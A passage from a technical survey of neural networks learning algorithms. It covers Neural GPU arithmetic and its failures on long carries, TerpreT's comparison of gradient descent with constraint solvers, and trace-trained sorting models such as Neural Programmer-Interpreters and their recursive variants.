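| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | – | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | – | 0% |

The LSTM could not fit even the training examples for multiplication. The Neural GPU made no errors on any sum or product in its tests, which used numbers up to a hundred times the training length. The tests stopped at about 2,000 bits only because the software could not handle longer numbers. The Neural GPU was the first neural network to learn an algorithm whose running time grows faster than the length of its input. The same design also learned to copy, reverse and duplicate strings of bits, and to sort the bits in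 a string.

Each of these scores comes from the best of 729 networks. Kaiser and Sutskever tried three values for each of six training settings, with a new random start every time. Usually, many of the 729 worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but only a few worked without error at 2,000. They also ran the stack network 729 times and kept the best.

Getting even a few networks to multiply correctly at 2,000 bits took several training aids. The network followed a curriculum, moving on to longer numbers only once it was good at shorter ones. Dropout, which sets a random few percent of the grid's values to zero during training, was necessary for any multiplier to reach 2,000 bits. Training was also hard because a 20-bit problem passes through 82 layers of the same two units. To make it easier, the network began with six separate sets of weights, used in rotation, and a growing penalty pulled them together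 into one. This last aid let almost all networks fit the multiplication examples, which few could do otherwise, but most still failed at 2,000 bits.

*Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* reported a larger experiment on binary multiplication, in which only 28 of 7,290 runs trained at 20 digits got below 1% error at 200 digits. Adding random noise to the gradients raised that number to 58. Most networks that fitted their training examples had therefore not learned multiplication, and the training loss did not show which ones had. Kaiser and Sutskever found that they could remedy this by averaging the outputs of five networks, which almost always gave a perfect score on binary tasks.

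### Decimal numbers

Kaiser and Sutskever could not train the Neural GPU to multiply in decimal, even with 128 numbers per cell instead of 24. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, succeeded by enlarging the network further and training it to multiply first in base 2, then in base 4, and only then in base 10. This sequence worked at all three sizes they tried, from 128 to 512 numbers per cell. Training on decimals from the start failed at the two smaller sizes and succeeded only occasionally at the largest. Using base 5 instead of base 4 worked less well.

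They also tested which of the original training aids mattered, with about 15 random starts on each of 13 tasks. With 24 numbers per cell, 41% of the networks got more than 99% of the longer test cases right, and with 128, 53% did. Starting with a single set of weights, which removed the rotation that Kaiser and Sutskever had thought crucial, made it harder to fit the training data at the larger size, but the share that generalised rose to 62%. Most other changes moved the figure by ten points or less, too little to detect with fewer runs.

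Price and colleagues then tested the Neural GPU on binary expressions with several numbers and all four arithmetic operations. A network trained on 41-symbol expressions got 30% of 201-symbol expressions exactly right.

### Long carries and leading zeros

The networks that did well on long random numbers failed on sums that people would find easy. Price and colleagues tested their adders on sums where a carry has to travel through many positions, as in 1111…1 + 1. The typical binary network failed when the carry had to travel more than about 20 places, and the typical decimal network failed after about six. The same networks got over 99% of much longer random sums exactly right.

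Adding examples with long carries to the training set did not fix this. The training numbers had 20 digits, so a carry could travel at most 20 places, and the retrained networks usually handled carries of 20 places but not 30.

Some random starts did better. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder 1,121 times and recorded the carry length at which each network began to get more than half its answers wrong. For 94% of them it was between seven and nine digits. About 5% reached at least 33 digits, 1% reached 52, and the best reached 112. They estimated roughly that it would take 200 million training runs to find one that could carry across 1,000 digits. (A power law drawn through the 5% and 1% figures alone gives a few million, which is no more practical.)

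Multiplication also failed on some small numbers padded with zeros. One network multiplied random 100-digit decimal numbers with under 1% error, and it correctly gave 4 for 2 × 2. When each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, the network's answer had a block of stray digits in the middle of the leading zeros. It got 0…03 × 0…05 right but 0…02 × 0…03 wrong. A randomly chosen network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits padded this way.

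Networks from different random starts failed on different zero-padded products, so averaging several networks removes those errors. But they all failed on long carries, so averaging can't fix those. Kaiser and Sutskever's five-network average might therefore score perfectly on random sums and still be unable to add 1 to a long string of 1s.

Papazov and colleagues cite these failures as the reason for their repeated-digit tests.

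### Why random tests miss it

In a random binary sum, a carry starts wherever both bits are 1, which has probability 1/4. It keeps travelling through each position where exactly one bit is 1, which has probability 1/2. A chain covering at least *k* positions therefore begins at a given place with probability 1/4 × (1/2)^(*k*−1), or 1/2^(*k*+1). In an *n*-bit sum there are *n* − *k* + 1 places where it could begin, so the expected number of such chains is

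`(n − k + 1) / 2^(k+1)`

which is about *n*/2^(*k*+1) when *n* is much larger than *k*. For 2,000 bits and a chain of 30, this is 2,000/2^31, or about 0.0000009. The probability that a sum contains at least one such chain can't be larger than the expected number, so it happens less than once in a million sums. A tester would need about 750,000 random sums for an even chance of seeing one. Writing down 1111…1 + 1 takes one.

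The typical binary adder, which fails when a carry covers more than 20 positions, would get about one random 2,000-bit sum in 2,100 wrong, so it would most likely get a perfect score on a thousand of them. In decimal, two random digits add up to at least 10 with probability 0.45, and to exactly 9, which passes a carry on, with probability 0.1. A random 100-digit sum therefore contains a carry chain of seven or more digits about once in 24,000 tries, and an adder that fails at seven looks perfect on random tests. A random 100-digit number begins with 99 zeros once in 10^99.

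Engineers have known since 1946 that long carries are rare. The longest carry chain in a random 2,000-bit sum averages about ten positions, according to a formula in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008), and doubling the length of the numbers adds only about one more. Longer random numbers are therefore a weak test of carrying, even when they are a hundred times longer than those in training. They do test other things, such as whether the network can still combine bits that are 2,001 places apart.

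It also suggests how a network could fail in this way. Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, in *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, analyse an adder that works on all positions at once. It adds each pair of bits without carrying, writes the carries one place up, adds those in the same way, and repeats until no carries remain. On random 2,000-bit numbers this takes at most 13 rounds on average. A network that had learned to do about 20 rounds correctly before its signal faded would almost always add random numbers correctly. Price and colleagues did not work out what their networks were doing, so this is only a possible explanation.

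The training data also did little to expose the fault, because they gave gradient descent almost no long carries to learn from. Among 10,000 random sums of 20-bit numbers, about 54 contain a carry chain of ten or more positions, and there is only about a 1 in 200 chance that any of them has a chain running the full length.

### A network that trains reliably

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, tried to make successful training depend less on chance. They simplified the design to a single column of cells and a single unit, applied *n* times, and dropped the rotating sets of weights. They also trained on all lengths together and made two changes to the update rule.

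Freivalds and Liepins first changed the squeezing functions. The usual σ gets close to 1 but never reaches it, so a stored value leaks a little at every update, like the "carry" weight in the leaky adder, unless the other half of the formula restores it. They replaced σ and tanh with straight-line versions that go flat at exactly 0 and 1 for σ, and −1 and 1 for tanh. Gradient descent has no slope to follow in the flat parts, so they added a small penalty for going too far into them. The second change let a third of each cell's numbers come from the left-hand neighbour and a third from the right-hand one, in place of the cell's own previous values. Data can then move along the grid without passing through the tanh.

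All five networks they trained on binary multiplication got close to 100% of the bits right on 200-bit numbers, after less than 15 minutes of training each. The original design, trained for comparison, reached 90% in only some runs. The straight-line functions contributed most. Without them, the networks fitted the training examples easily but did badly on longer ones. Kaiser and Sutskever had used a milder version, stretching σ a little and cutting it off at 0 and 1, and reported that it helped slightly. Price and colleagues found that without a similar cut-off on tanh, the share of small networks that generalised fell from 41% to 29%.

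The changes that made Neural GPUs generalise better let a cell settle at an exact value and stay there, much as sharpening does for the heads of a Neural Turing Machine. This qualifies Kaiser and Sutskever's closing remark that their network needs no discrete state to learn a symbolic algorithm, although nothing forces a cell to take one of a finite list of values.

"Reliable" here refers to accuracy on individual bits, a much easier standard than getting every bit of a product right. At 2,000 bits, all five networks got more than 90% of the bits right and two got more than 99%. This falls short of the claim in the paper's introduction that all five stayed under 1% error at a hundred times the training length. Many of the longer products contained at least one error. The best network got 19 of 1,024 products wrong, and most networks also made a few mistakes on short products, sometimes including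 ones from the training set.

Freivalds and Liepins could not train their networks to multiply decimal numbers in the usual form either, but they succeeded when they wrote each decimal digit as four bits. They did not need to train the networks on other bases. Two of the five networks trained on five-digit numbers had less than 1% error on 50-digit ones.

They tested on random numbers and reported no trials with the long carries or leading zeros that had caused earlier failures. They referred readers to Price and colleagues for the cause of the remaining errors, and wrote that it was still unclear why some networks generalise and others don't.

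Nearly a decade later, a close relative of the Neural GPU did handle long carries correctly. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a convolution with 99 weights on 16-bit addition and applied it repeatedly until the row stopped changing. It was right on random sums and on 1111…1 + 1 at every length tested, up to a million bits. At a million bits, the random sum took 22 steps and 1111…1 + 1 took 1,000,001. Wei used argmax to turn every cell back into a definite symbol after each step, and trained the network on the correct single step of the procedure. Kaiser and Sutskever's network had neither the discrete state nor the training on intermediate steps.

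## Gradient descent against constraint solvers on the same problems: TerpreT, 2016

The inventors of the Neural Turing Machine and the Neural GPU compared their machines with other neural networks, but did not test whether a conventional synthesizer would have found the algorithm sooner from the same examples. That comparison is hard to make fair because a network and a synthesizer usually search different sets of programs. Gaunt and colleagues at Microsoft Research addressed this by building a language called TerpreT. A researcher describes a machine and its unknown program once, and TerpreT translates the description into four forms, one for gradient descent and three for other kinds of solver.

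### One description, four solvers

The simplest machine in the TerpreT paper has a tape of five cells, each holding 0 or 1. The first two cells are the input and the last is the output. A rule table sets each cell after the input based on the two cells before it, with one entry for each of the four possible pairs of values. This table is the program. If the input 1, 0 should give the output 1, eight of the 16 possible tables fit. These include any table with 1 for the pair (1, 0) and 0 for the pair (0, 1), which fills the tape with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. More input-output examples would narrow the choice.

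For gradient descent, TerpreT replaces each table entry with the probability that the entry is 1. Every later cell then has a probability too:

`P(next = 1) = Σ P(a) P(b) R(a, b)`

The sum runs over the four pairs of values (*a*, *b*) that the previous two cells can hold, and *R*(*a*, *b*) is the probability in the table for that pair. Suppose *R*(1, 0) is 0.8, *R*(0, 1) is 0.3 and the other two entries are 0.5. The third cell is then 1 with probability 0.8, the fourth with 0.34 and the fifth with 0.64. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right output, here 0.44. If gradient descent drives the loss to zero and all four table entries to 0 or 1, the table is an ordinary program that fits the example.

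The figure of 0.64 is an approximation. If someone drew whole tables at random with these probabilities, 71% of them would give the right output. The figures differ because the machine can use the entry for (1, 0) twice, for the third cell and the fifth. In a real table the entry has the same value both times, but the formula treats each use as an independent draw. Computing the exact figure requires checking all 16 tables, or every possible program in the case of a larger program.

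The other three forms keep the program discrete. One is an integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which the unknown program entries must be 0 or 1. Another is a list of logical constraints for Z3, a general-purpose solver, which looks for whole numbers that satisfy all of them. A typical constraint is "if the third cell is 1 and the fourth is 0, the fifth equals the entry for (1, 0)". The last is a partial program for Sketch, Solar-Lezama's synthesizer. It specifies the machine but leaves out the rule table, which Sketch fills in by proposing candidates and testing them against counterexamples.

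### Twelve tasks

Gaunt and colleagues tested four machine models on three tasks each. The models were a Turing machine with a short circular tape, a circuit of logic gates, and two kinds of machine code. In the "basic block" code, every instruction ends in a conditional jump. In the "assembly" code, instructions run in order unless one of them is a jump. For each task, they used the smallest machine that could solve it. The circuit tasks had 8 or 16 examples, which covered every possible input, and the other tasks had 5.

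Each of the three discrete solvers had one attempt per task, with a four-hour limit. Gradient descent had 20 random starts with plain settings, then up to 2,400 more runs (20 starts for each of 120 random choices of settings such as the learning rate and the amount of noise added to the gradients). In the table, percentages are the share of runs that found a correct program, times are in seconds, and a dash means the solver ran out of time.

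| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, plain | Gradient descent, best settings | Linear program | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: flip every bit | 10^4 | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Turing machine: put a 0 in front | 10^9 | 60% | 100% | 17 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Turing machine: subtract 1 in binary | 10^9 | 5% | 25% | 192 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Circuit: swap two bits if a third is 1 | 10^10 | 0% | 0% | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
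| Circuit: add three bits | 10^13 | 0% | 0% | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Circuit: add two 2-bit numbers | 10^22 | 0% | 0% | 13,077 | 174 | 355 |
| Basic block: fetch an array item | 10^14 | 15% | 50% | 98 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Basic block: subtract 1 from each array item | 10^19 | 0% | 5% | – | – | 559 |
| Basic block: fetch a linked-list item | 10^33 | 0% | 0% | – | – | 5,493 |
| Assembly: fetch an array item | 10^13 | 20% | 90% | 3.6 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
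| Assembly: subtract 1 from each array item | 10^20 | 0% | 0% | – | – | 69 |
| Assembly: fetch a linked-list item | 10^29 | 0% | 0% | – | – | 17 |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and the linear program solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six at least once. On binary subtraction, a plain gradient descent run took 163 seconds and one run in 20 succeeded, so finding a solution took about 54 minutes, compared with 1.6 seconds for Z3. The best settings raised the success rate to 25%, but only 2% of all 2,400 runs succeeded, so finding those settings would have required a search too.

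Gradient descent failed most clearly on the circuits. On the two smaller ones, each run took 35 to 80 times as long as Z3 needed to solve the task, and none of the 2,400 runs on either task succeeded. When the researchers made the runs five times longer, one run found the swap circuit and three found the three-bit adder.

Gaunt and colleagues added a harder task, merging two sorted lists, with about 10^103 possible programs. None of the four methods, including Sketch, solved it in 40 hours. Sketch's speed also depended on the choice of machine. It took an hour and a half to find the linked-list program in one kind of machine code and 17 seconds in the other, although both can express the same programs.

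### The parity chain

Gaunt and colleagues built a puzzle that is trivial for a person to find out why gradient descent fails. *K* bits sit in a ring. The first bit is 0 and every bit must equal its neighbours, so all the bits are 0. In the relaxed version, each bit has a probability of being 1. If two neighbours have probabilities *m* and *n*, they agree with probability `m n + (1 − m)(1 − n)`, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these agreement probabilities.

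Consider three neighbouring bits with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1. Lowering the middle one would make it agree more with the bit on its left and less with the bit on its right, by the same amount. More generally, the slope for a bit with probability *m* is proportional to

`m (1 − m) [(1 − 2l)/A + (1 − 2r)/B]`

where *l* and *r* are the neighbours' probabilities, and *A* and *B* are the chances of agreeing with them. For the pattern 0, 0.5, 1 this is 0.25 × (1/0.5 − 1/0.5) = 0. Bits that are already at 0 or 1 don't move either, because *m*(1 − *m*) is zero for them. A ring of eight bits can therefore get stuck at 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, with an island of wrong bits that nothing pushes back to 0.

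One can build such a trap by setting every second bit to 0 or 1 freely, then giving each bit in between its neighbours' value if they match and 0.5 if they differ. Every pattern built this way has zero gradient. About half the bits are free, so there are at least 2^((*K*−1)/2) of these traps, which is more than 10^19 for 128 bits.

Some of these traps are weaker than others. If an island consists of a single 1, the loss falls when that bit and the two half-way bits beside it all move towards 0 together, so a small disturbance can free it. An island of two or more 1s is a true local minimum. In a ring of four bits only the single-1 island fits, and plain gradient descent never failed at that length. Its success rate fell quickly on longer rings:

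| Length of ring | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of 100 settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| Average over all settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The 80% at length 64 came from one lucky choice of settings for which the random starting point hardly mattered. No choice of settings worked at length 128. The other solvers easily solve the ring at all of these lengths.

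Gaunt and colleagues think traps of this kind also explain the failures on real programs. A plausible example is a program whose early lines have converged on one register for a running total and whose later lines have converged on another. The gradient then pushes a line between them equally toward both registers, and the line stays a mixture of the two.

### What the test leaves open

The twelve tasks measure how quickly a method finds a short, readable program that fits the examples on a machine somebody else designed. Gaunt and colleagues say they deliberately limited the test to search. It does not measure whether a program found from five examples is correct on other inputs, and it treats each task separately, so a method can't use what it learned on one task in the next.

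Making each machine as small as possible probably also made gradient descent less likely to succeed. Gaunt and colleagues tested this on a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. With the minimum of two gates and two wires, 36% of random starts found a solution, compared with 60% when there was a spare gate and a spare wire. Similarly, as the researchers added gates and wires for the three-bit adder, gradient descent succeeded more often and its expected time per solution did not clearly rise, while Sketch got slower. One explanation, from research on large neural networks, is that when there are more numbers to adjust, a point with zero slope is more likely to have a direction that leads downhill. The spare gates can be removed afterwards.

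The researchers also could not explain why the Neural Random-Access Machine, an earlier system with a neural network as its controller, had solved tasks that gradient descent in TerpreT could not. They suggested that its design let several partial solutions develop side by side, because it runs every instruction at every step. But it was not easy to train either. According to Feser and colleagues, on some tasks it succeeded from only 5%, 7% or 22% of random starts, even after a large search for good settings.

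### Writing part of the program by hand

One response was to have gradient descent learn only part of a program. In *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*, Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016) let a programmer write most of a program in Forth, an established programming language, and leave slots for small neural networks to fill. In their sorting program, the handwritten part makes repeated passes along the list, as bubble sort does. The network in the slot takes two numbers and either swaps them or leaves them in place.

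After training on a few hundred lists of two or three numbers, this program sorted lists of 64 perfectly. After training on lists of four, it placed only 21% of the numbers correctly at length 64. A looser version, in which the network also had to learn how to rearrange the numbers, placed 8% correctly. Longer training examples gave worse results because sorting a list of four takes 120 machine states, and backpropagating through all of them made training unstable.

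Addition needs fewer steps and was easier to train. The programmer supplied the schoolbook procedure, and the slots learned to turn two digits and a carry into an output digit and a new carry, which involves only 200 cases. Trained on inputs of 24 digits in total, the program added correctly on inputs of up to 128. It also rounded its memory to exact values at test time, so small errors could not build up as they do in the leaky adder. Once the slots handle all 200 cases correctly, a program like this adds correctly at any length, because the programmer wrote the part that deals with length.

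Feser and colleagues put the extra structure into the language rather than into each program. Besides the fixed memory allocation described earlier, they supplied ready-made loops over lists, registers that later steps could not overwrite, and separate storage for numbers, pointers and truth values. Making it impossible to mix up these types helped, whereas penalizing mix-ups had made no difference to training.

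The languages were tested on 13 list tasks, with 300 runs for each. No run in an assembly-like language without built-in loops solved any of the tasks. In the language with all the added structure, 99% of runs learned to compute the length of a list, 38% to sum it, 18% to reverse it and 2% to find its largest item.

Feser and colleagues also ran λ², a search-based synthesizer for list programs that works in milliseconds, and it solved ten of the 13 tasks. One of the three it missed was returning the second-to-last item, and one of their gradient-trained languages learned that task in 23% of runs. The best success rates on the other two were 1% and 0.33%, or one run in 300. Added structure therefore closed much of the gap between gradient descent and search in which programs they could find, but gradient descent remained slower and less reliable.

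### Programs that read images

Constraint solvers need symbolic inputs. In *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries*, Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) chose tasks where the inputs were pictures of handwritten digits. In one task, each example was a two-by-two grid of digits, labeled only with the sum of the top row. The system had to learn a program that moved to the correct cells and added their digits, while also training a neural network to read the digits. The network could learn from the sums only because the program was differentiable.

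The system trained on eight such tasks in turn, keeping its image-reading networks from one task to the next. Its final accuracy was 86% to 87% on the four sum tasks and 98% to 100% on the four tasks with handwritten arithmetic signs. Networks without a program inside them reached at most 60% and 51%, respectively.

The last task was to work out a handwritten expression of any length, which requires a loop. Only two of 100 random starts found the right program, although there were only about a million possibilities. The two successful runs had trained on expressions with two digits, but the loop they found works for any number of digits. The remaining errors come from misread digits. The network read 97.5% of digits correctly, so if any misread digit makes the answer wrong, an expression with 16 digits comes out right about two-thirds of the time.

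This last task makes a weaker case for gradient descent than the earlier ones. The networks had already learned to read digits and signs, so a solver working on their outputs might also have found the loop. The researchers compared their system only with other neural networks. *HOUDINI* (2018), which builds on this work, describes a system that divides the job in a similar way, using symbolic search to choose the program's structure and gradient descent only to train the networks inside it.

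### Guiding the search instead of replacing it

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) cites TerpreT's results as a reason to keep discrete search and speed it up with a neural network. The network predicts from input-output examples which functions the program contains. Suppose a list of positive and negative numbers turns into −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The outputs are all negative multiples of 4 in descending order, which suggests a program that keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order.

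The network learns these associations from a large set of automatically generated programs. The search then tries programs made of the most likely functions and adds less likely ones only if it fails, so a wrong prediction usually slows the search rather than preventing it from finding a program. If search time grows as the number of functions raised to the power of the program's length, cutting 34 functions to 10 makes the search for a five-line program about 450 times faster. In tests by Balog and colleagues, this approach found programs at least about ten times faster than strong search methods without the network. The programs were comparable to the simplest problems on programming-competition websites.

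### Learning the language as well

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the traps depend partly on the language. The researchers trained one network to turn examples into a short string of tokens and another to carry out the tokens one at a time. The language emerged from this training, with no instructions fixed in advance. For a new task, the first network guesses a program, and gradient descent then improves the guess from many nearby starting points.

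In one test, the networks trained on shifting a sequence left by one to five places and were tested on shifts of six to ten. Their first guesses were never right. Drawing more guesses from the same network raised accuracy to only 10%, while gradient descent raised it to 99%. The networks had learned one token for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two. For a shift of eight, gradient descent found a combination of four of the first and two of the second. On tasks that required chaining two operations seen only separately in training, accuracy rose from 17% to 91%.

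These results depended on pushing the second network towards definite symbols at each step. When the researchers removed the noisy relaxation that does this, average accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks fell from 97% to 5%.

Gradient descent can search a space of discrete programs when training has shaped the language to suit that search. But these programs are only a few tokens long, can't branch, and can't pass numbers as arguments to instructions. Macfarlane and colleagues did not compare their system with Z3 or Sketch. On a harder version of DeepCoder's tasks, their system was competitive with a neural synthesizer trained with the correct programs.

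Others no longer use gradient descent to find the program's structure. Sheneman (2026), in *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, still describes gradient descent over program structure as notoriously hard. In his system, a language model proposes the program, for example a model of how a battery loses capacity, and gradient descent adjusts only its numerical constants. Gradient descent can't adjust a constant that appears only in a test such as "is *x* below this threshold?", because a small change to the constant usually leaves the output the same, so its gradient is zero.

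## Sorting learned from recorded steps: from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter to a discretised insertion sort, 2015 to 2026

The systems in TerpreT had to find a program from inputs and correct outputs alone, and so did the Neural Turing Machine when it sorted items by priority. An execution trace of a sorting program also lists every comparison, swap and pointer move, so a learner trained on traces has to reproduce an algorithm instead of inventing one. Sorting is a good test of this training because many algorithms produce the same output. A network can therefore return sorted lists without following the steps in its training traces, and researchers can check whether it follows them.

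### A controller that calls programs

Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas trained a network on traces in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* and gave the network the same name. Its core is an LSTM that selects the next step. Its memory holds one vector for each program it has learned, such as "swap two numbers", and a key for finding that vector. Its encoder turns the part of the environment visible to the core into a vector. For sorting, the environment is an array of digits with three pointers. Two mark neighbouring positions to compare, and the third counts the sweeps made so far.

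At each step the core receives the current program's vector, that program's arguments (three whole numbers) and the encoder's vector. It outputs a key, new arguments and the probability that the current program has finished. The machine then runs the program whose key in memory matches best. As in ordinary software, it saves the core's state on a stack, starts the new program with a blank state, and restores the old state when the new program returns. One program, ACT, calls no others and changes the environment directly, by moving a pointer or swapping two digits.

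Reed and de Freitas taught the Neural Programmer-Interpreter bubble sort, which sweeps through an array from left to right, swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats. They split the algorithm into small programs. BUBBLESORT alternates between BUBBLE, which makes one sweep, and RESET, which moves the pointers back to the left. BUBBLE calls BSTEP once for each pair of neighbours. BSTEP calls COMPSWAP, which swaps the pair if necessary, and RSHIFT, which moves both pointers one place to the right. The traces record all of these calls, so the model learns from the algorithm's division into programs as well as from its actions. Training raises the probability that the core assigns to each correct next entry in the trace.

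This division reduces the computation needed for training. Bubble-sorting 20 digits takes 20 sweeps of 19 comparisons, but no single program makes more than about 40 calls, and the researchers could train on each program's calls separately. The division also limits where errors can build up, because the array, the pointers and the program names are all discrete, and the core's continuous state lasts for only one call.

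### Sixty digits

The training set had 1,216 traces, 64 for each array length from 2 to 20. The trained machine could sort arrays of up to 60 digits. An LSTM without subprograms, trained on the same number of examples, failed beyond length 25. Traces also let the machine learn from few examples. When Reed and de Freitas fixed the length at 20, their machine sorted almost perfectly after 8 examples, whereas the LSTM needed more than 250.

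At about 60 digits, the sweeps began to take the wrong number of steps. The encoder also indicates when a pointer has reached the end of the array, and stopping there is correct at any length, so the core's output must also have depended on something else. During a sweep, the core's state persists through all of BUBBLE's calls to BSTEP, of which there were at most 19 in training but 59 at length 60.

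A long loop doesn't always fail. The same kind of machine, trained on sums of up to 20 digits, added correctly at every length Reed and de Freitas tried, up to 3,000 digits. It writes each carry on a scratch pad, so the carry can't fade as it does in the leaky adder. But the core's state still persists through a loop over all the columns, so longer sums could go wrong.

### Replacing loops with recursion

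Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, removed the long loops. A recursive program solves a problem by doing a small part of it and then calling itself on the rest. A recursive BSTEP looks like this:

```
BSTEP:
    if the right pointer is past the end of the array, return
    call COMPSWAP    (put this pair in order)
    call RSHIFT      (move both pointers right)
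    call BSTEP       (do the rest of the sweep)
```

Cai and colleagues kept the existing network and rewrote only the traces, since any program in the machine's memory could already call any other, including itself. The pointer moves and swaps are unchanged, but each BSTEP now runs inside the previous one. Every call starts with a blank state, so the core never has to carry anything from one pair to the next.

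Two versions of bubble sort, one recursive and one with loops, were trained on 100 arrays of at most two digits. The recursive version then sorted all 30 random test arrays at every length tried, up to 90. The looping version sorted 7% of arrays of length three and none of length eight. This was a harsh test for the looping version, because sorting two digits never takes a sweep of more than one comparison. A fairer test used a slightly different bubble sort, trained on two arrays of seven numbers and one of six. The looping version sorted 87% of arrays of length seven, 7% of length eight and none of length nine, while the recursive version again sorted 100% at every length tried, up to 70.

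Quicksort gave a similar result. It picks one number, moves the smaller ones to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side in the same way. The recursive version, trained on four traces of arrays of length five, sorted every test array, up to length 70. The looping version sorted 60% of the arrays correctly at length 15 and none at length 70.

Cai and colleagues found that making only the outermost loop of bubble sort recursive helped little. The program sorted 23% of arrays of length three and none of length eight, because it still used loops within each sweep.

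### A proof from one array

Recursion also allowed Cai and colleagues to prove that a trained network sorts arrays of every length. The core's output during a call depends only on the program, its arguments and the observations made during that call. Suppose that someone lists every sequence of observations that can occur within a single call when the algorithm runs correctly. If the core takes the right step for every sequence on the list, it can't take a wrong step on any array. Cai and colleagues write the condition as

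`for every i in V, M(i) = P(i)`

in slightly simplified notation. *V* is the list, *M*(*i*) is the network's next step after the observations *i*, and *P*(*i*) is the correct program's next step.

With loops, the list of possible observation sequences never ends, because a longer array gives a longer sequence in a single call of BUBBLE. With recursion, the list is short. In the bubble sort proved correct, the core receives only four yes-or-no facts: whether the left number is no larger than the right one, whether each of the two pointers is inside the array, and whether the sweep counter has reached the end.

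BSTEP has seven possible sequences. If the right pointer is already past the end of the array when the call begins, the program returns at once. Otherwise the pair starts either in order or out of order. COMPSWAP always leaves it in order, and after RSHIFT the next pair is in order, out of order, or missing because the sweep is over. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 sequences, and the immediate return is the seventh.

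Suppose the core gets all seven right. A call to BSTEP with no pairs left then returns, as it should. A call with one pair left puts that pair in order and calls BSTEP again with none left. If BSTEP is correct with *m* pairs left, it is also correct with *m* + 1, so it is correct for a sweep of any length. The same argument covers the program that moves the pointers back to the left, which also calls itself, and BUBBLESORT, which calls itself after each sweep.

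One array of ten numbers produced every sequence on the list for all the programs involved, so the check was to run the trained network on that array and compare its steps with the correct program's. A single array was also enough for quicksort: 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7.

The size of the check depends on what the core receives. In Cai and colleagues' first version of bubble sort, it received the two digits being compared. BSTEP could then begin with any of 100 pairs and continue with any of ten digits or the end of the array, so the check would have needed more than 1,100 sequences instead of seven. They therefore replaced the digits with the result of the comparison, which also lets the program sort numbers of any size. Their adder still received digits, and its check needed 20,181 sums.

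The proof covers the network and assumes that the ordinary code around it works. That code compares the numbers, moves the pointers and counts the sweeps. The proof also requires the list *V* to be complete, and Cai and colleagues derived that list by reasoning about the correct program.

### What the teacher supplies

This guarantee requires a lot of human knowledge. Before training starts, someone has to have a correct recursive algorithm, divide it into subprograms, and record every call. The core then only has to learn a small table of responses, which is why four traces could be enough for quicksort. Building the list for the proof requires the correct program again.

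The choice of subprograms also affects whether a proof is practical. An earlier version of quicksort did just as well in tests, but its extra functions and kinds of observation made the list too hard to work out, so Cai and colleagues changed the algorithm. They note that their method fails for inputs such as handwritten digits or speech, where the possible observations may be unlimited. They hoped to train later systems on non-recursive or partial traces. Papazov and colleagues went some way towards this by training controllers on traces that hide the expert's internal state.

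### Instructions and speed

A learned program that copies bubble sort is as slow as bubble sort. Each swap of two neighbours corrects only one pair of numbers that are in the wrong order, and a random list of *n* numbers has *n*(*n* − 1)/4 such pairs on average. Sorting 1,000 numbers therefore takes about 250,000 swaps, however the controller chooses them. Good sorting algorithms need a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, which is about 10,000 for a list of this length. To match them, a learned program needs instructions that can move a number a long way at once.

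Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, redesigned what the controller could observe and do, and trained it to imitate existing algorithms. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to favour programs that used fewer operations. The resulting program sorted correctly at every length they tested, with a number of operations proportional to *n* log *n*. On lists far longer than those in training, it used fewer operations than hand-written algorithms, including quicksort. The traces gave it a correct starting point, and it improved on them because its instructions allowed a faster algorithm.

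### One processor for thirty algorithms

In these systems, a small network makes decisions about data held in an ordinary array. A separate line of research keeps the data inside the network, as vectors, so that it might eventually run classical algorithms on messy inputs such as live traffic conditions. Veličković and Blundell (2021) named this field neural algorithmic reasoning in a paper of the same title, and wrote that neural networks cannot guarantee correct results even for sorting. Cai and colleagues had given such a guarantee four years earlier, but only for a network that receives a few symbols at a time.

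The field's standard test is a set of 30 textbook algorithms, which Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) published in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. "CLRS" is shorthand for the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, taken from its authors' initials. Each item in a list is a node in a graph, with its own vector. A network called the processor updates all the vectors at once, using messages that the nodes send each other. The same processor runs repeatedly, usually once for each step of the algorithm it is learning. Small decoder networks then turn the vectors into answers.

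One of the algorithms is insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and slots each into the part of the list that is already in order. The list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 becomes

```
2 5 4 3 1
2 4 5 3 1
2 3 4 5 1
1 2 3 4 5
```

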